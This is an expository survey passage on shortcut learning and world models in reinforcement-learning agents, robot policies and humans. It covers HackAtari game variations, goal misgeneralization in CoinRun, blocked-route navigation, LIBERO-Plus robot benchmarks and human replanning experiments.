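Unlike the planners in the previous section, a trained policy that acts without a search makes no predictions to compare with what happens next. It may also choose the right action because of a feature that merely accompanies the important one, which researchers call shortcut learning. Such a policy scores well only while the two features occur together.

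### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent keeps moving its paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can therefore line up its own paddle using the opponent's paddle as a cue. Training does little to favor the ball as a cue instead, because both cues lead to nearly the same moves and the same reward.

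Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, separated the ball's movement from the opponent's by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving toward the agent. The average score of PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy directly from reward, fell from 18 to −15 on a scale from −21 to 21, and DQN's fell from 19 to −15. An agent that followed the ball should have played about as well as before.

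Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, would not have revealed the problem. Blüml and colleagues point out that these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays sensibly.

### Changing a game by editing its memory

The altered Pong belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 220 variations on over 30 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers edit the console's memory while a game runs. For Pong, they found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that speed shows the ball moving toward the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

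Other variations include:

- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stop moving.
- In Space Invaders, the protective shields move sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.
- In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, the blocks line up and stay still.
- In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze has a different layout.

The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The experimenters then tested them on the variations without further training.

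For comparison, they recruited people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. Participants practiced the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The paper's appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text also gives the number of participants as 134.

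The table shows average scores before and after the change. IMPALA is an agent with a more complex network than most of the others.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing, player colored red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
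| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where two police cars now chased them constantly, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired by then, or that they had learned a safe path that didn't carry over to the new layout. If the second explanation is right, people had overfitted to the maze too, though much less than the agents.

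IMPALA handled the variations best among the agents that play from raw pixels. Its average score across all variations, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, stayed above that of professional game testers. But it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

That count depends on how the experimenters measure a loss. They subtract a random player's score from each result. If S is the agent's score, R the random player's, and S′ and R′ the same scores after the change, the relative change is

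((S′ − R′) − (S − R)) / |S − R|.

In Ms. Pac-Man, this gives a loss of 37% for people and 98% for PPO. The formula gives clear losses of more than half in nine games when applied to IMPALA's raw scores. The tenth game is Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 but the random player's rose from 63 to 90. IMPALA apparently did worse than chance to begin with, so a percentage loss means little there.

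### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

Some agents receive the positions or outlines of the objects on the screen, much like the object-based world models described earlier. This makes them resistant to color changes. When the player in Boxing turned red, an ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, but a version that received only object outlines scored 96 before and after the change. The outlines also helped in Pong, where the score fell only from 19 to 12 when the opponent stood still.

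Outlines helped much less with most changes to how a game works. When the two fighters in Boxing swapped positions, the outline version fell to −65 while ordinary PPO still scored 57. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs toward her joey, both versions scored 0 after the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed. The most robust object-based agents, SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their performance on nine of the 15 games.

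Removing color from the input prevents an agent from relying on color, but the agent can still rely on typical positions or the opponent's habits.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

The title of the HackAtari paper claims much more than the experiment can support, because the experiment can't separate the effect of people's knowledge from outside the game from the effect of a better way of learning. Someone who has crossed a street already knows that a parked car won't run them over, whereas the agents learned everything from one game's pixels and rewards. Blüml and colleagues discuss this outside knowledge, including intuitive physics and an understanding of other agents' intentions, and argue that designers should build more of it into agents.

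The people could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were frozen. They all played the variation last, so extra practice may account for part of their improvement. A control group that played the original game in all three phases would have shown how large this effect was.

The choice of variations also favors people. The researchers define a simplification as a change after which people do at least as well as before. For the human study, they picked variations that had made most agents do worse and that they expected people to handle. Some of the other variations helped agents. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106.

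An agent can also lose points after a change and still play well. After the change to Ms. Pac-Man, IMPALA scored about the same as people, and in Space Invaders PPO still scored four times as much as people. In many games, though, the agents lost an advantage built up over weeks of play and fell to near a beginner's level. In others, such as Frostbite, they could barely score.

None of this accounts for the agents' poor play in Pong or Boxing, where the original policy would still have worked if it had relied on the right features. The experiment is convincing evidence that the policies are brittle, but weaker evidence of a general gap between reinforcement learning and human intelligence.

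### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that has learned a shortcut can keep its skills when the environment changes but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In 2022, di Langosco, Koch and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

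CoinRun generates a new level for each attempt, so training varied in most respects. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so training didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end.

The Kangaroo result looks similar but probably has a different cause. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents preferred fighting enemies to rescuing the joey. The game awards points for punching monkeys, so the agents had been trained to fight them, and removing the monkeys took away a source of points.

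### Instructions that lead into a blocked passage

A robot that follows spoken or written directions can take a different shortcut by carrying out the instruction without working out where it leads. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent receives directions such as "walk straight down the hall" and moves between fixed viewpoints in a scan of a real building. In the standard tests, every passage in the directions is open.

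*Navigating Beyond Instructions* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed this assumption. The study blocked one, two or three links on the described route, always leaving another way to the destination, and used an image generator to add an obstacle such as a suitcase or a sofa to the view. An attempt succeeded if the agent stopped within three meters of the destination. The table gives success rates in percent for two agents, DUET and HAMT, in buildings they had not trained in. DUET keeps a map of the places it has seen, while HAMT stores its past observations without building a map.

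| Agent and training | No blocks | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT, open routes only | 65 | 34 | 22 | 16 |
| HAMT, full method for blocked routes | 67 | 51 | 43 | 38 |
| DUET, open routes only | 72 | 44 | 31 | 23 |
| DUET, blocked routes simply added | 65 | 65 | 63 | 60 |
| DUET, full method for blocked routes | 72 | 67 | 65 | 63 |

Some of the initial drop comes from the longer routes. One block lengthens the average route from 6 viewpoints to 8.15, or from 5 moves to 7.15. If DUET were equally and independently likely to fail at each move, the extra moves alone would lower its success rate from 72% to about 63%. The observed rate is much lower, at 44%, so most of the loss seems to come from the mismatch between the directions and the building.

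Before training on blocked routes, DUET, which has a map, led HAMT by 7 to 10 points whether or not there were blocks. After this training, its lead with three blocks grew to 25 points. The map apparently helped DUET find detours only after training had rewarded it for finding them.

Simply adding blocked routes to the training data lowered DUET's success rate on open routes from 72% to 65% and lengthened its average path from 17 meters to 25, as if there were obstacles everywhere. Hong and colleagues avoided most of this by starting with open routes and gradually increasing the share of blocked ones to half. Their method also puts a placeholder on DUET's map about three meters beyond an obstacle, so that the agent can look for another way there. With three blocks, DUET's success rate was 56% without the placeholder and 66% when the agent was given exact information about what lay behind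 each obstacle.

Newer navigation agents still have trouble with changes in their surroundings. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that moving people and rearranged furniture cause problems because the agents' memory is designed for a world that stays the same. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) tested general-purpose models that steer a simulated robot without being trained specifically for navigation. In one run, the threshold of an open door blocked the robot. From step 87 to step 191, forward commands had no effect and the same images kept recurring, and the robot never entered the room.

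### Robot arms that reach for where an object used to be

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, usually after training on demonstrations. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many of these models score above 90%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see.

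Experimenters tested how three models, OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, responded to larger changes. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the experimenters replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the gripper closed on nothing where the bottle usually stood. The robot also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

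OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same behavior in a larger set of models in *LIBERO-Plus*. Several models' performance dropped little when the experimenters added distracting objects but much more when they moved the target. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the experimenters changed the requested object from soup to tomato sauce, robots often still went for the soup, and success fell almost to zero.

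Models lost relatively little performance when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, but this does not necessarily show that they understood the language, because a model that ignores instructions is also unaffected by rewording. If each training scene is paired with a single task, the policy can identify the task from the image alone, and the instruction adds no information.

### Which changes still cause trouble in 2026

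LIBERO-Plus has become a common test for newer models. It contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, divided among seven kinds of change. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official procedure is to train a model only on the standard demonstrations and test it once on each variant.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) tested the model MCF-Proto, *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) tested a model of the same name. The table compares these models' success rates, in percent, with results that Fei and colleagues published in 2025.

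| Model | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2025) | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

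Changes in lighting and background cause these models little trouble, whereas the small world models failed when the canvas changed color. A new starting pose for the arm was the hardest change in 2025, but by October 2026 one model could handle it almost completely. This change resembles a forced detour, because demonstrations that always start from the same pose don't show how to act from a different one, just as taxi routes without wrong turns don't show how to recover from one.

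Moving the camera changes both how a scene looks and how positions in the image correspond to positions in space. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* suggests that models are brittle to this change because they output movements in fixed room coordinates, so similar actions can require very different numbers. MCF-Proto instead expresses movements relative to a local frame that it determines from its observations.

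The camera scores also depend on how many cameras a robot has. The test moves only the camera that watches the scene from outside, so a second camera on the robot's wrist keeps its usual position relative to the hand. OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% with the wrist camera and 10.4% without it. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered the model's success rate by less than two points, but moving the camera reduced it to 9.8%.

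Some of these camera changes are large. The camera may be twice as far away or swing around the scene by up to 75 degrees. *RoboSeed* also cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so a lower score in one category doesn't identify the cause of the failures.

ΔWAM's reported overall score of 87.8% also needs care, because it is inconsistent with the separate scores, which include 58.4% for changed object layouts. With the official number of variants of each kind, the overall score could be at most 83.4%, even if the model never failed under image noise. The evaluation may have used a different mix of variants.

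Training on more varied demonstrations helps when they include the kind of change the robot will face. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Better pretraining may also help. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a model with a strong vision-language network outperformed earlier models on LIBERO-Plus without this extra data.

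### A robot that asks a web map for a new route

For a closed street, a robot doesn't need a policy that has learned every detour if it can consult an explicit planner. Patel, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *WayTrace*, built a delivery-style robot on this principle. It has four parts:

1. A web map supplies a walking route with turn-by-turn directions.
2. Every two seconds, a vision-language model reads the directions, a satellite image and recent camera pictures, and gives one short command, such as "cross the road".
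3. A second model draws the path for that command onto the current camera image.
4. A policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the path and avoids obstacles.

The second model could easily have learned to ignore its commands, as the robot arms did. Recordings of people walking show only the path each person took, so a model could predict the path from the picture alone. Patel and colleagues therefore paired the same picture with several commands, such as taking the left or right fork, each with its own path. Adding 863,000 of these examples raised the model's path score from 79.3 to 83.3 out of 100.

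In a simulated Zurich, WayTrace completed 83% of 30 runs with perfect satellite positioning and 63% when the position drifted by about seven meters. Three models that follow language commands completed at most 7%, even when a program with access to the robot's true position issued commands tuned for each model. On real streets, WayTrace completed three trips of up to 426 meters without intervention and a 1.37-kilometer trip during which an operator corrected its command twice.

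Patel and colleagues demonstrated rerouting once, in simulation, with a construction fence blocking a street on the planned route. When the robot was directed to turn into that street, the path-drawing model didn't draw a path through the fence, and the robot continued along the sidewalk. Once past the street, it requested a new route from the web map and reached its destination by going around the block. The robot also requests a new route when it has strayed ten meters from the old one, which lets it recover from a missed turn. Neither case required retraining, because the learned parts receive the new route as ordinary directions.

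The web map can help only if it shows the closure or if another route is shorter from the robot's new position. The robot must also detect that the street is closed. Its path-drawing model sometimes draws paths through obstacles and leaves the motion policy to avoid them, so the robot could wait at a fence without requesting another route.

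## How people replan when a route or a rule changes

The WayTrace robot in the previous section got around a fence by requesting a new route from a web map. People do this too, but someone who knows a town can also replan without help. In the toy town, a driver at A who hears on the radio that B–G has closed can choose A–C–D–G without seeing the closure.

In explicit structural reasoning like this, the driver corrects one part of a mental layout or rule and can then use the corrected version to make any new plan. But Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations* that searching a model takes time, so an agent that has to act quickly may do better with stored answers. Experiments suggest that people use both models and stored answers, and that they are worse at correcting their maps than the radio example implies.

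### Tolman's maps and the detour experiments

The psychologist Edward Tolman made the term "cognitive map" famous in 1948, partly to explain how rats behaved in mazes with blocked paths. In a detour experiment that he and Charles Honzik published in 1930, three paths led from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest, and paths 1 and 2 shared their last stretch. When a barrier blocked path 1 before the shared stretch, the rats switched to path 2, as they would if they were following a simple ranking of habits. When the barrier was on the shared stretch, path 2 was still next in that ranking, but it was blocked too. Most of the rats turned back and took path 3 instead, as if they knew that paths 1 and 2 joined.

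In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues tested whether rats could find a shortcut. The rats learned a roundabout route to food, then found the route blocked and had to choose among new paths leading in different directions. The most popular path, which about a third of the rats chose, pointed almost exactly to where the food had been. But a lamp stood near the food, so the rats could have headed for the light. Other laboratories had mixed success repeating the result.

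The evidence is still mixed on how well rats and people find detours and shortcuts. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) cites many studies in which they found good ones and others in which they didn't. Rats often need several exposures to a set of paths before they switch to the best shortcut, and they may fail to pick it out from a set of new paths. People can be poor at judging directions between places in a maze with walls, which makes shortcuts hard to find.

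A successful detour also doesn't show how the animal found it, because a rat that explores at random after meeting a barrier will sometimes take the right path. More recent experiments therefore record whole routes and compare them with the routes that particular algorithms would produce.

### Rats and people in the same changing maze

de Cothi and colleagues gave nine rats and 18 people the same sequence of detours. The rats ran on a square platform of 100 removable sections, each 20 centimeters wide, and the people moved through a virtual copy at the speed of a rat. The goal was hidden and never moved. A rat that waited there for five seconds got chocolate milk, and a person got a gold star worth money.

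After participants had trained on the complete platform, the experimenters removed sections, leaving impassable gaps. Participants completed ten trials on each of 25 layouts in turn, starting each trial on a layout from a different place. They had 45 seconds to reach the goal.

Both rats and people adapted quickly, and some took nearly the best route on their first trial with a new layout. People generally reached the goal more often and by more direct routes than the rats, although the rats did better on three of the layouts. They also tended to spend time in the same parts of the maze, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two species.

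The experimenters compared these routes with those of three learning agents. A model-free agent stored only the value of each move. A second agent stored a successor representation, the table of expected future visits described earlier. A model-based agent learned which sections were connected and searched for a route.

To measure the fit, de Cothi and colleagues made each agent follow the path that a rat or person had taken. At every step, they converted the agent's values into probabilities for the available moves. An agent fits well if it gives high probabilities to the moves the participant chose. The first two rows of the table give the difference in log-likelihood between two agents, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give to the whole set of routes.

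| Comparison | People | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Successor representation over model-free | 1,911 | 842 |
| Successor representation over model-based | 538 | 225 |
| Trials that the successor representation fits best | 70% | 60% |

The successor representation fits best in both species, and the model-based agent comes second. The gap between them is consistent across individuals but fairly small on any one trial. If the figure of 538 is a total over all 4,500 human trials, as it appears to be, the successor representation made the route on a typical trial only about 13% more probable than the model-based agent did.

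The experimenters also trained each agent on a participant's earlier paths and then let it choose its own routes. The model-free agent did worst, because it tended to stay in the same region when a gap blocked its usual route and often failed if the new route led away from the goal at first. The model-based agent reached the goal more often than people did in the first five trials on a layout, and about as often in the last five. Its overall success rate was the closest to people's, but the successor representation agent matched their choices better.

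In the first five trials on a new layout, people's routes were closer to the model-based agent's than to the successor-representation agent's. In the last five, they were closer to the successor-representation agent's. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people search when a layout is new and switch to stored predictions, which take less computation, once they are doing well enough. However, the later trials also had longer and more complex routes, so the shift could be a response to difficulty instead of practice.

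These results rank three classic agents, but the real strategy may differ from all three. The agents all treat the shortest route as the best, whereas a rat may prefer a safer one. The rats spent more time than people along the platform's edge, which may help explain why the agents fit the rats' behavior less well than people's.

### Changed rewards and changed connections

In the maze, participants could discover a gap on their way to the goal. Revaluation experiments are stricter because, after a change, they show people only the later part of a route and then ask them to choose from the start. This is essentially the LoCA test from the section on local changes, with people instead of agents.

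In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues showed 58 people two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then showed only the second and third pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes. In the reward condition, the two final rewards swapped places. In the connection condition, each second picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. Both changes reversed which sequence was better, so anyone who could combine the old first step with the new information should have changed their preference equally in both conditions.

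People changed their preference more when the rewards had moved than when the connections had changed. They still adjusted partly to new connections, and did so well above the level in a control condition where nothing had changed. Neither stored values nor a full search would produce a difference between the two kinds of change, and a pure successor representation would not have adjusted to the new connections at all. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with some model-based search. People also took longer to answer after a connection change, which is consistent with extra computation.

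A simpler explanation is that people search a map but learn new connections more slowly than new rewards. A second experiment, with 88 people making choices in a virtual castle, tested this by adding a "policy revaluation" condition, in which a large reward appears in a room that the old plan never visited. Only a reward has changed, so slow learning of connections shouldn't matter. A successor representation still fails, because it records almost no visits to that room. People did about as badly as when connections changed. In both conditions, the odds that they switched to the better first move were roughly half the odds after an ordinary reward change.

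A larger experiment has since replicated the main result but not this one. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people online, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a virtual bar or apartment with ten states. Participants learned the best of four paths over 24 trials. They then completed nine trials that started partway along the paths, where something had changed, and finally chose again from the beginning.

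| Learner | Reward changes on a familiar path | Connections change | Reward appears where the old plan never went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation of the old plan | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| Full search of a correct model | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| People, 2017 | Adjust best | Adjust partly | Adjust partly |
| People, 2026 | Adjust well | Adjust little | Adjust well |

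The gap between changed rewards and changed connections was larger than in the 2017 study. In the apartment, low-risk drinkers who had seen the connections change were no more likely to switch paths than those in a control condition where switching was a mistake. The gap was smaller in the bar for both groups of drinkers. Musial and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on stored values there.

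The last column of the table is a problem for the original explanation, because people coped with new rewards in unvisited places as well as they did with other reward changes. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store a successor representation based on random choices rather than on their usual plan. Their participants had to try every path once at the start, which could have helped them form such a representation.

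On the toy map, suppose a driver has stored the visits that follow from turning at random at every intersection until reaching G, with the same discount of 0.9 per move. If the delivery moves from G to D, a driver at B gets a value of 4.7 for turning back to A and 0 for going on to G, so the driver turns back. The successor representation of the old plan gave 0 for both. But if B–G closes and the delivery stays at G, a driver at A still gets 7.1 for moving to B and 5.8 for moving to C, so the driver enters the dead end. People showed this pattern in 2026.

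Slower learning of connections would produce the same pattern. Musial and colleagues found that the random-choice explanation fit somewhat better, but they say their data can't rule out slower learning. They also found that people answered faster after connection changes than after reward changes (552 versus 599 milliseconds), which is hard to explain if people were searching a map. In the 2017 study, people had answered more slowly after connection changes. Musial and colleagues propose giving people more trials after the change, which would improve the choices of people who learn connections slowly but not of those who rely on a stored successor representation.

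Other mechanisms may also contribute to people adjusting better to changes in rewards than to changes in connections. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, reproduced this difference with a neural network that stores individual experiences and retrieves those most similar to the present situation. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes an experiment with 24 people on whether replaying memories between decisions helps them carry a local change back to an earlier choice, much as a Dyna agent rehearses imagined moves. The evidence for the difference is fairly solid, but the reason for it is still open.

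### How London taxi drivers plan

The tasks above had between six and 100 states. London taxi drivers learn more than 26,000 streets, too many to search one by one in their heads. Researchers at York, University College London and the Champalimaud Foundation measured how long drivers paused to think while planning journeys across the city. According to the University of York's *London cabbies’ planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025), the drivers planned the most difficult parts of a route first and filled in the rest around them.

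The drivers' pauses fit a plan built around the most important junctions in the network. If they had worked through each route in order, their thinking time should have depended more strongly on how far along the route they were.

The university contrasts this with a satnav that "calculates every possible route", but standard search programs never list every route, and some of the fastest ones for road maps also give important junctions special treatment. The drivers' method therefore looks like a good version of explicit planning.

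Planning around a few major junctions could also make replanning take less effort. If a side street closes, a driver may need to change only the stretch between two of those junctions. The study measured ordinary planning, though, so it doesn't show how drivers handle a closure.

### Useful maps that don't fit together

A mental map can be useful without being geometrically accurate. In 2017, Warren and colleagues had people walk through a virtual hedge maze with two "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them without their noticing. No flat map could show this maze correctly. People still learned their way around it and used the wormholes to shorten their routes. When they tried to walk straight to an object, the wormholes shifted the directions they took, so these directions didn't fit any single flat layout.

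Warren and colleagues concluded that people store something like a graph, in which paths with approximate lengths and angles connect places. This is enough for planning detours, because closing a path only removes a link from the graph. It is less reliable for shortcuts across unfamiliar ground, which depend on the lengths and angles.

The result resembles the tangled street maps that Vafa and colleagues drew from the taxi models' routes. But the hedge maze really was inconsistent, and people learned its links well enough to use them. Manhattan has a consistent map, and the taxi models' routes implied streets that don't exist. An impossible map is therefore weak evidence of poor navigation, but a false street can make a route fail.

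### Working out the rules of a small world

In most of these experiments, people already understood how the world worked and had to update only one part of it. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested whether people and AI models could discover the rules first. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. A player explores a world for as long as they like, without rewards, and may reset it at any time. Each world then has three tests:

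- The player watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the right contents for the last frame from six options.
- The player explores the world again while one of its rules changes partway through, and has to identify the moment of the change.
- The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five reasoning models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. The human score was 90.2%, and the best of the five models, o3, scored 27.5%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026.

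| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden frame | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Changed rule | 19.8% | – |
| Target arrangement | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| All tests | 39.9% | – |

Spotting a changed rule was by far the hardest test for Opus 4.6. On target arrangements, an agent that pressed buttons at random for up to 1,000 steps succeeded 39.9% of the time, which makes Opus 4.6's result there less impressive. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are several releases newer, so these scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

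Warrier and colleagues calculated the human score of 90.2% by taking the 80th percentile, rather than the average, of about 20 people's scores on each problem, because many online participants seemed to make little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, five successes in 20 attempts are enough for full marks. If every participant had only a 35% chance of solving each such problem, this method would still give a human score of about 90%. The real participants may have done much better than that, but the published comparison is between a strong group result and a single attempt by each model. It shows that people can solve nearly all of these problems, but it is much weaker evidence of how a typical person compares with a model.

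The models' scores also depended on the prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26% across four prompts on a subset of eight worlds.

### Resets as experiments

How people explored is more informative than the total scores. People reset at least once in each of the 43 worlds. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of them, and o3 never reset in three. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. They scored 0.64 on a measure of how closely the actions before and after a reset matched, while the models scored between 0.19 and 0.36. Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to test a rule, because any difference in the outcome probably comes from the change.

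People also triggered an average of 92.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more rules. But Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more rules than any other model despite skipping resets most often, so resets can't be the only way to explore well. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that resets cause better learning.

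Exploration is only part of the difficulty. On the hidden-frame test, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that their observations contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to those rules. This resembles the path reuse that Dai, Yang and colleagues found in small transformers, though here the model had inferred the outdated rule minutes earlier rather than learned it in training.

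Warrier and colleagues built a program with access to each world's true rules, but it still scored below people on all three tests. It looked for changed rules by acting at random and searched for target arrangements only ten moves deep. A low score on this benchmark can therefore result from a wrong world model or from poor use of a correct one.

### Where people differ from learned models

Like learned models, people can store predictions that go out of date. People who saw only the changed connection often failed to take it into account at the start of the route.

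The clearest contrast between people and learned models is in how few observations people need to replan. Nine trials with a new reward were enough to change many people's first move, even when the reward was in a place they had rarely visited. PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed to adjust similarly in the LoCA tests after far more experience, unless researchers changed how the models stored old data. The human tasks were much simpler, with clearly labeled states instead of raw images of a moving arm. On problems that small, a program with a table of connections and full replanning would probably beat people, since such a program had zero regret in the LoCA grid test. The contrast therefore applies to neural networks that have to learn their states and update shared weights, not to artificial planners in general.

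People also had information that the agents lacked. Musial and colleagues told their participants to watch for changes, but DreamerV2 had no warning that a reward might move. As in the Atari comparison, people could draw on experience from outside the task. A fairer test would give a language model and a person the same written warning and the same few observations of a changed connection, then ask both to plan from the start.

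## What a failure under change says about a model's representation

A learned planner's failure after a small change shows that it has no proper world model only if a planner with one would have coped with the change. People often draw this conclusion, but it can be wrong, as the AutumnBench program that knew the true rules still scored below people. The conclusion also depends on what "a proper world model" means.

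### One wrong turn, several causes

Suppose B–G closes on the toy map and a car at A still sets off toward B on its way to G. Very different planners could make this mistake:

- A sequence model has memorized the route A-B-G and has no map at all.
- An explicit planner has a perfect map of the old streets, but nobody has told it about the closure.
- A planner has a camera view of the closed street, but its encoder misses the barrier.
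- An agent has corrected its map but still acts on values it stored before the closure.
- A planner has the corrected map but searches only two moves ahead. G is now three moves from A, so it finds no route and has to guess.

Only the first of these lacks a world model. The random-walk taxi model adds another possibility, since its map was good and most of its illegal turns came from losing track of its position.

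Experimenters can separate these causes by replacing one part of the system at a time with a perfect version. They can give the planner information about the closure, correct its position, recalculate its stored values, or run an exhaustive search on its learned model. If a repair removes the failure, they have found at least part of the cause. Min and colleagues used this method by replacing the predictions of image-based planners with real outcomes.

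Success can also mislead, because a model can handle closures without searching for a route. The toy map has 20 possible trips and 32 combinations of open and closed streets. Someone could work out the best next move for each of the 640 cases and store the answers in a table. Looking up a move in the table would then work for every closure, and a network trained on enough closures might come to resemble that table.

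### What counts as having a world model

Whether that table has a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for dynamics predictors, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires a world model to represent only what is needed for useful prediction and control. By that standard, a map without the street A–C is good enough for trips from A to G until B–G closes.

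In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a stricter definition of the term, based on a network's internals. They point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful.

Let w be the state of the world, m(w) a simplified description of it, such as the car's intersection, and z the network's activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, satisfies

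g(z) = m(w),

at least approximately. This is the idea behind a probe. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is "learned" if no equally simple function gives m(w) directly from the network's input. A network that receives satellite coordinates doesn't have to learn where it is.
- It is "emergent" if no equally simple function gives m(w) from the output. A network trained to report its location must represent that location.
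- It is "causal" if changing the represented state changes the output accordingly.

One of their examples is a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron therefore meets the causal condition for sentiment, although it doesn't determine which character comes next.

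The definition covers only states, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could therefore meet every condition by representing where the car is but not where any street leads, and a planner needs both. They also allow for networks that combine a partial world model with unreliable rules of thumb, so the question of whether a network has a world model may not have a yes-or-no answer.

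### Robust decisions require a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start from behavior and ask what a robust agent must have learned. They model the environment as a network of causes and effects, with probabilities for each variable given its causes. A shift fixes or transforms some of these variables, possibly at random, and the agent is told which shift has occurred. They prove that if an agent decides well under every such shift, an observer can reconstruct the causal network from its decisions alone.

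The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. As an illustration, a dispatcher decides each morning whether to fit a van with snow chains, and gains 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Ice normally forms with an unknown probability q. An experimenter now forces ice to form with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the total chance of ice is

p + (1 − p)q.

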